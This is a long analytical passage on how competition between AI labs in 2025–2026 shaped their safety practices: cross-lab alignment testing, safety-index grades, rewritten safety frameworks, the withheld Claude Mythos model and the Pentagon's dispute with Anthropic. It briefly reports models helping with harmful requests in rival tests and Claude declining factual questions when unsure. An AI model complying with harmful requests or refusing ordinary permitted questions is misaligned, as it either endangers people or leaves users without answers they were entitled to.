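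Two months earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its previous models. They were meant to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them under its own rules, but could no longer rule that out. Anthropic had no competitor's example to follow. In July OpenAI took similar precautions against biological misuse with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. This could be the "race to the top" that Amodei had hoped for, but OpenAI's framework already called for such safeguards, so the company might have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

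These protections show that developers under pressure will still spend money and accept some inconvenience for safety. But neither company had to give up a launch for them, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if caution meant losing its lead.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards so that the other's testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated conversations that involved difficult or high-stakes choices. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that companies should compare notes on such tests because no single team could explore all the ways to design them.

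The results were mixed for both companies. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in many of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The companies published findings that favoured a rival, which suggests they were not only looking for advertising material and makes the exercise more credible.

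In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry needed to work out how to cooperate on safety despite "the war for talent, users, and the best products". Around the time of the safety-testing exercise, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken rules against using the model to build competing products. Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise.

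The tests covered models that were already public, so neither company could use the tests to delay the other's launch. They did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had just launched. Goldman (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the companies had tested each other's models before release, which does not match the August exercise.

Competition law may also limit this kind of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action can deter companies from working together on safety even when the law would probably allow it. Sharing test results is one of the easier forms of cooperation to defend. An agreement to pause development at a certain danger level would be harder to defend, because regulators could see it as competitors restricting output. Felstead therefore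 wants the US government to issue guidance or create legal protection for joint safety work.

### An independent set of grades

Individual cases show little about whether the industry as a whole was getting more or less careful. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has tried to measure this by having outside experts grade the companies. The scores below use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. They come from the July 2025, December and 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

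| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The three leading companies' scores rose or held steady in the second half of 2025 and changed little after that. OpenAI's letter grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03, too little to mean much. Only xAI's score fell by a large amount. All five companies were competing in much the same market, so if competition always weakened safety practices, all five should have declined. The gap between Anthropic and xAI suggests that management matters a great deal.

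For the 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The institute averages their grades. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers, despite the complaints of April 2025. The grades measure published policies and disclosures better than they measure how much time a tester had with a model in a particular week.

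Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks and that many of its reviewers share its worries. This probably lowers every company's marks more than it changes their ranking. xAI did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, so the reviewers had less information about the company. The institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use that year, so small changes between editions are hard to interpret. The 2026 edition criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause, but the overall scores barely reflect this change to their written rules.

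*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, looked more narrowly at what companies disclose and found that they scored worse than before. But the centre had raised its standards for several indicators and added new companies, so its figures cannot show how much of the decline came from companies becoming more secretive.

### Meta's offers

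Meta had fallen behind by the spring of 2025, when Llama 4 disappointed many developers. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally contacted researchers at rival companies.

Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said offers of this size were for a few senior people and were not simply signing bonuses. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who had led a team building AI models at Apple, for more than $200 million. By August, TechCrunch was describing packages of $100 million as normal for top researchers.

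At least eight researchers left OpenAI for Meta within weeks. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and said that the company was revising its pay. Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". In August OpenAI gave special bonuses, some reportedly worth millions of dollars, to around 1,000 research and engineering employees. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers person by person. He said it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked their name.

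There is little sign that the competition for researchers emptied any company's safety teams. Most of Meta's publicly known hires had worked on making models more capable. OpenAI's biggest known loss of safety staff had come earlier. Nearly half of its safety researchers left in the six months before October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Higher pay could still affect safety indirectly. Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR need people with many of the same skills but cannot offer millions of dollars. The competition for researchers also gave them more bargaining power, which they could in principle use to demand more time for testing, but public accounts of their negotiations in 2025 are mostly about money and computing power.

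### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best models on many benchmarks. In a memo to employees on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. Google had used the same phrase three years earlier for its response to ChatGPT.

Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. He asked employees to move temporarily to teams working on it and arranged daily calls for those in charge. To free up staff, OpenAI postponed its plans for advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, an assistant that prepares a personal morning update. None of the postponed projects named in these reports was a safety project, and delaying the health agent could have reduced some risks.

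OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the company had been working on the model for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The memo is strong evidence that a rival's success changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but much weaker evidence about safety testing, because the employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, not necessarily safer. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so the postponement of its advertising work lasted only a few weeks.

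## April 2025 to April 2026: safety rules rewritten with rivals in mind

Companies publish their safety frameworks, so these are easier to study than Altman's "code red" memo, which outsiders know about only because someone leaked it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say in theirs that a less careful rival could lead them to change their own precautions. They wrote these documents for the public, so the wording is a poor guide to private motives, but a company has little reason to invent an awkward exception to its own safety rules.

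### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework ties the protections a model needs to what the model can do. The company chooses which dangers to track and sets a capability threshold for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

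Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and sometimes slower ones, such as laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends whether to treat the model as having crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A model at the High level needs strong protection against misuse before release. At the next level, "Critical", a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level, and promises to halt development of any such model until it has.

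METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks of this kind, including Meta and xAI. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. Their weakness is that the company that wants to release a model usually also sets the threshold, judges the tests and can rewrite the rules.

### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set limits on release and development that did not depend on competitors. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place. It could continue developing models that scored "high" but not "critical".

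OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version has a section on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what others have already created. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

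OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This argument is most convincing when the rival's model is just as capable and easy to get, because a would-be attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use the rival's model instead. It is less convincing if the rival's model is a little weaker or has few users.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3. The rival could not then use a similar clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. So the companies would not push each other's safeguards down to zero, but the least careful developer would set the level for both.

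Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have released. The special conditions for lowering requirements do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could become more lenient as other companies did without announcing that it had used the exception. It does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may shorten or redact them.

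Fortune (2025) cited several critics of the new clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Critics also objected that OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as a danger its framework must track. Under the new rules, the disputed finding that GPT-4o might be too persuasive to release would not trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies suited it better. It did not mention competitors as a reason for this change, so the revision as a whole is not simply a response to rivals.

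### Google's looser wording

Google DeepMind (2025) had expressed a more general reservation that February, in the second version of its framework. The company described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

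Google's reservation makes most sense for protection against theft. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a hostile government needs to steal only one of them, and will probably pick the least secure. But Google did not name an event that would release it from its protocols, whereas OpenAI did two months later. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether Google has ever relied on the reservation.

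Some of Google's later revisions were stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels". An analysis of that update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement, partly because of a higher security standard, but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

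### Anthropic gives up stopping alone

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, was more specific. If a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

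This promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version put this exception in footnote 17. Many people took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

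Anthropic also changed its safety rules in a version that took effect in May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the first model to get the protections that the company calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees added little. That may be right, but narrowing the standard days before having to meet it invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the old one.

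On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log of revisions that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, though it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old policy, if a model could do so, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to make such a case.

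The same revision, version 3.0, ended Anthropic's promise to hold back a model even if its rivals did not hold back theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include protecting the most powerful models against theft by hostile states, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

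Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer studies ended. Governments had been slow to act and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report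 by the research organisation RAND that called RAND's highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

A company without rivals would also have struggled with vague tests and impossible security standards, but it could have waited until it had solved these problems. Anthropic risked falling behind its competitors if it waited. It also acknowledges in the policy that the situation in which a careful developer stops and careless ones pull ahead "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected its rivals to do when it changed its rules.

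### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, or better ones, whatever other companies do. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff can use. In addition, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals. These goals are not "hard commitments", but the company will publicly grade its own progress towards them.

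If Anthropic concludes that AI is creating high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', show how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

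Three further promises depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and that no rival soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
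| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, these were models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, so skill at designing weapons alone would not qualify a model.

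The promise to match careful rivals also applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. Suppose four rivals have such models and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove it is careful. The chance that all four can do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. One secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from this promise, even if the other three had done everything right. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

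### Who would move first?

Anthropic's experience in 2022 supports part of its argument, since the company lost customers by holding back the first Claude and did little to slow anyone else. A long pause in 2026 would hurt Anthropic far more, because it has computing contracts to pay for and its researchers could leave for a company that was still building frontier models.

But the argument is weaker for short delays. A company that waits a month to fix a known problem does not lose its ability to do research, and it may lose few customers. The argument is weaker still for promises that require little sacrifice, as Williams and Freund point out. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of spending or staff for its safety goals, or to getting board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

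Williams and Freund also notice that Anthropic changed its starting point. Under its old policy, the company began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The two approaches can lead to opposite results, even though they may sound like the same promise.

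Suppose two companies are equally willing to be careful as long as the other is, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If both follow the old rule, they start out careful and stay that way because neither gives the other a reason to relax. Under the new rule, neither has to adopt strong safeguards until it sees the other do so, so both keep the safeguards they already have. The default matters because rivals use it to predict what a company will do.

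This is the best reply to Anthropic's reasoning, but it assumes that every important developer wants to be careful. If the example also includes one careless company, the old rule releases the other two as well. Given how differently the companies scored in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic could probably have found a rival that justified using its exception once models became dangerous enough. The old promise might therefore have failed at the same moment as the new one, when some developers were reckless and caution mattered most.

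The promise to pause would have failed more visibly, however, because Anthropic would have had to say publicly that the world was in danger and that it was going ahead anyway. An actual pause would have been an even stronger warning, since it is a costly signal of the kind Toner and her co-authors had recommended. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report with an alarming conclusion would get the same attention. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

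Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, was among those who thought the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, since admitting that it had could have forced the company to stop work. Removing that risk should make it easier for Anthropic to be candid, but it also makes the conclusion matter less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that the policy now has no hard commitments. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as a good argument.

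If the problem is collective, regulation is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally judge every frontier developer's case for safety. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's lobbying falls short of what its own reasoning requires. They also worry that other companies will copy its weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic hoped its influence would raise standards, but it could also lower them because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

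### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to stop even if its rivals did not, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It did not offer the model to the public because it considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected technology companies and other organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

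Anthropic's framework did not require this. The old policy had listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further study, and version 3.0 removed the references to them. The promise to be careful while in the lead did not apply either, because it concerns models that can greatly speed up research, especially AI research. Mythos is therefore evidence that Anthropic will sometimes go beyond its written rules, and that those rules left out a danger that turned out to be urgent within weeks.

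Critics suggested commercial reasons for the decision. A large model is expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might not have been able to offer the model to the public anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, especially for a company preparing to sell shares. Restricting access also makes it harder for competitors to train their models on the restricted model's answers.

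All of these could be true, and the security concern could be too. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which would be surprising if it only wanted to ration scarce computing power to those who would pay most. But free credits are also an ordinary way to win large customers. The timing of a wider release would be better evidence. Opening access when new capacity arrived would suggest that Anthropic had waited mainly for computing power, while opening it once safeguards worked or defenders had repaired the worst flaws would suggest that it had waited for security.

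The decision was also easier than the one the old promise had covered. Anthropic could keep selling its other models and believed it was ahead in this skill, so it could wait without losing customers to a careless rival. Mythos weakens the claim that competition always forces a developer to release its best model immediately, but it would be a harder test if a rival were selling an equally dangerous model to everyone.

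### Revisions after February

Anthropic kept editing its policy. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of its promises required it. The sentence commits Anthropic to nothing, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that its policy ruled out pausing alone.

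At the end of April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that the company assesses its own work. Anthropic had also promised to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July it reduced that promise to at least 200 employees, with the rest getting a minimally redacted version. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

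The July version also redefined a "highly capable" model, which changed when Anthropic promises to delay. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81 times.

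But the doubling test is not met if automation only keeps progress steady while other sources of improvement run out, even if AI tools are doing most of the work. Anthropic explained that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress may not lead to. Its models could therefore take over much of its research, and give it a large advantage over its rivals, before either promise to delay applied.

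## February to June 2026: the open feud between OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk

In the last week of February 2026, as Anthropic was giving up its promise to pause alone, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its remaining limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then cut it off, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Of the public quarrels in these months, this one most clearly affected decisions about how AI may be used. OpenAI and Anthropic also fought over advertising, accounting and which would go public first, and Musk took OpenAI to trial, but those fights had more to do with reputation, money and old grievances.

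### Advertisements about advertisements

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, each brand in the advertising trial was to commit at least $200,000. On 4 February Anthropic answered with satirical commercials for the Super Bowl. They had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Treachery", and all carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

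The argument behind the campaign had some substance. *Claude is a space to think*, a post Anthropic published with it, gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant would normally go through the possible causes, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept apart from the answers would reward a company for keeping people talking. It reserved the right to change this policy and promised only to explain why if it did. Going without advertisements was also fairly easy for Anthropic, which earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, whereas OpenAI had more than 800 million users, most of whom paid nothing.

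Altman replied that evening in a post calling the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way they showed (quoted in PPC Land). He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. He also called Anthropic "authoritarian" for blocking other companies from its models (Tech Brew, *A heated rivalry*). Daniela Amodei said on television that the campaign was not about OpenAI or any other company (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). Her claim is hard to believe, because the campaign mocked advertising in chatbots weeks after OpenAI announced its own plans for such advertising.

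Altman's reply addressed how the commercials depicted advertising, but not the argument about keeping people talking. OpenAI defended its plan without changing it, so the quarrel was mostly about image.

Two other events that week had more to do with how the companies build and test models. On the Tuesday, Altman announced that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness. Researchers had more often moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. On the Thursday, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later. OpenAI may well have timed its announcement to compete, but it must already have finished the model, so the timing is weak evidence of how long it spent on testing.

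### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The best account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because it draws on both sides' emails and on undisputed facts. Anthropic let military users do things that ordinary customers could not, including conducting offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

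In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why he did not think the law was enough. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but thought current models made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

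The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also feared that Anthropic's software might stop working during an operation. He cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret mission abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But according to press reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president in January. The two accounts may be compatible, since an executive could have asked about the mission without objecting to it.

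Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. That remark is the clearest sign of competition in the dispute. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to comply or do without the best models. Because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, Anthropic had much less bargaining power.

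Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the two threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. On 26 February, Amodei refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

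The military still used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Anthropic's refusal. Goldman, citing The Washington Post, noted that Claude was being used as part of Maven, a system built by the data company Palantir that helps officers identify and rank targets. Anthropic's limits did not forbid this kind of use, and Amodei promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover.

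### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. It nevertheless accepted a contract allowing use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

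Neither company has published its whole contract, so Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* called a thorough comparison impossible. The known terms still differ clearly.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, no "unconstrained" monitoring of private information; from March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
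| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | Only in the cloud, never on the weapon or device itself |
| Technical checks | Limited monitoring that Anthropic cannot see and that cannot block anything | Safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates, with its own cleared staff involved |
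| If the customer breaks the terms | Anthropic has only its contractual rights | OpenAI may end the contract |

Anthropic's limits covered more, but OpenAI's contract seems to give it better ways to detect violations. The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. That supports OpenAI's complaint that other developers relied too heavily on written policies. But OpenAI's safeguards can only enforce limits that are in its contract. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control over some weapon, the published clause would no longer forbid OpenAI's models from directing it.

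OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the published passages give a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract rules out. This barrier is useful, but it might not stop a weapon with a reliable data link from taking instructions from a model in the cloud.

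The original surveillance terms did not mention purchased data, Amodei's main example of surveillance that the law allows. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed within days on new language that covered such data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the change. The new clause still relies on words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate", and people could disagree about whether they cover information on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

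Anthropic lost its contract, but its public refusal probably helped OpenAI get a stronger one. Anthropic had explained the gap in the law two days before OpenAI published its terms, so critics could use that explanation to judge them. Amodei's "race to the top" assumes this sort of outside pressure, although in this case the company that set the example lost the customer.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon contract. In September it published a heavily redacted Pentagon document, obtained through a lawsuit, calling for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the signed agreement did not contain it. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked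 "draft". The Pentagon may have released the wrong document, but confirming this would require the complete signed contract.

### Amodei's memo and the rivals' employees

A few hours after OpenAI announced its deal, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and amounted to "safety theater". He called many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". The memo leaked on 4 March. According to Daily Sabah, he also accused Altman that month of exploiting the dispute for OpenAI's benefit.

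In its defence, OpenAI said it had tried to calm the dispute by asking the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and by telling the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. It also said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. These claims may all be true, but OpenAI did not make its own deal conditional on better treatment for Anthropic, and its signing gave the Pentagon a replacement for Anthropic on the day it needed one.

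Amodei wrote the memo for colleagues, so it is good evidence of how little he trusted Altman. It is weaker evidence about the contract, because he had only hours to consider the terms. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The phrase "safety theater" was too harsh for a contract that gave OpenAI real technical controls, but the change of 2 March suggests that the first version was less protective than OpenAI had claimed.

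On 13 March, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting "in their personal capacities", filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief is more credible than a statement from Anthropic's staff because the signatories' employers stood to gain customers if Anthropic lost. It also shows that the feud between the chief executives did not extend to all their employees. But the signatories could not bind their companies, and the brief did not change what OpenAI had agreed to sell.

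### Two courts disagree

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude days before the designation. Immediately after it, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". By the summer the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

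The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted in April that Michael had made up to $24 million by selling xAI shares after the Pentagon struck deals with the company. This is a reason to read his memorandum carefully, but it does not show that he wrote it to help a competitor.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, so it could prevent the model from performing a task the military needs. The judges accepted that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the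 Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so both could be right about the law. Their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Lin's evidence of retaliation is strong for the sweeping measures. The refusal of a contract term does not explain, for example, the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The appeals court's explanation better fits the narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems.

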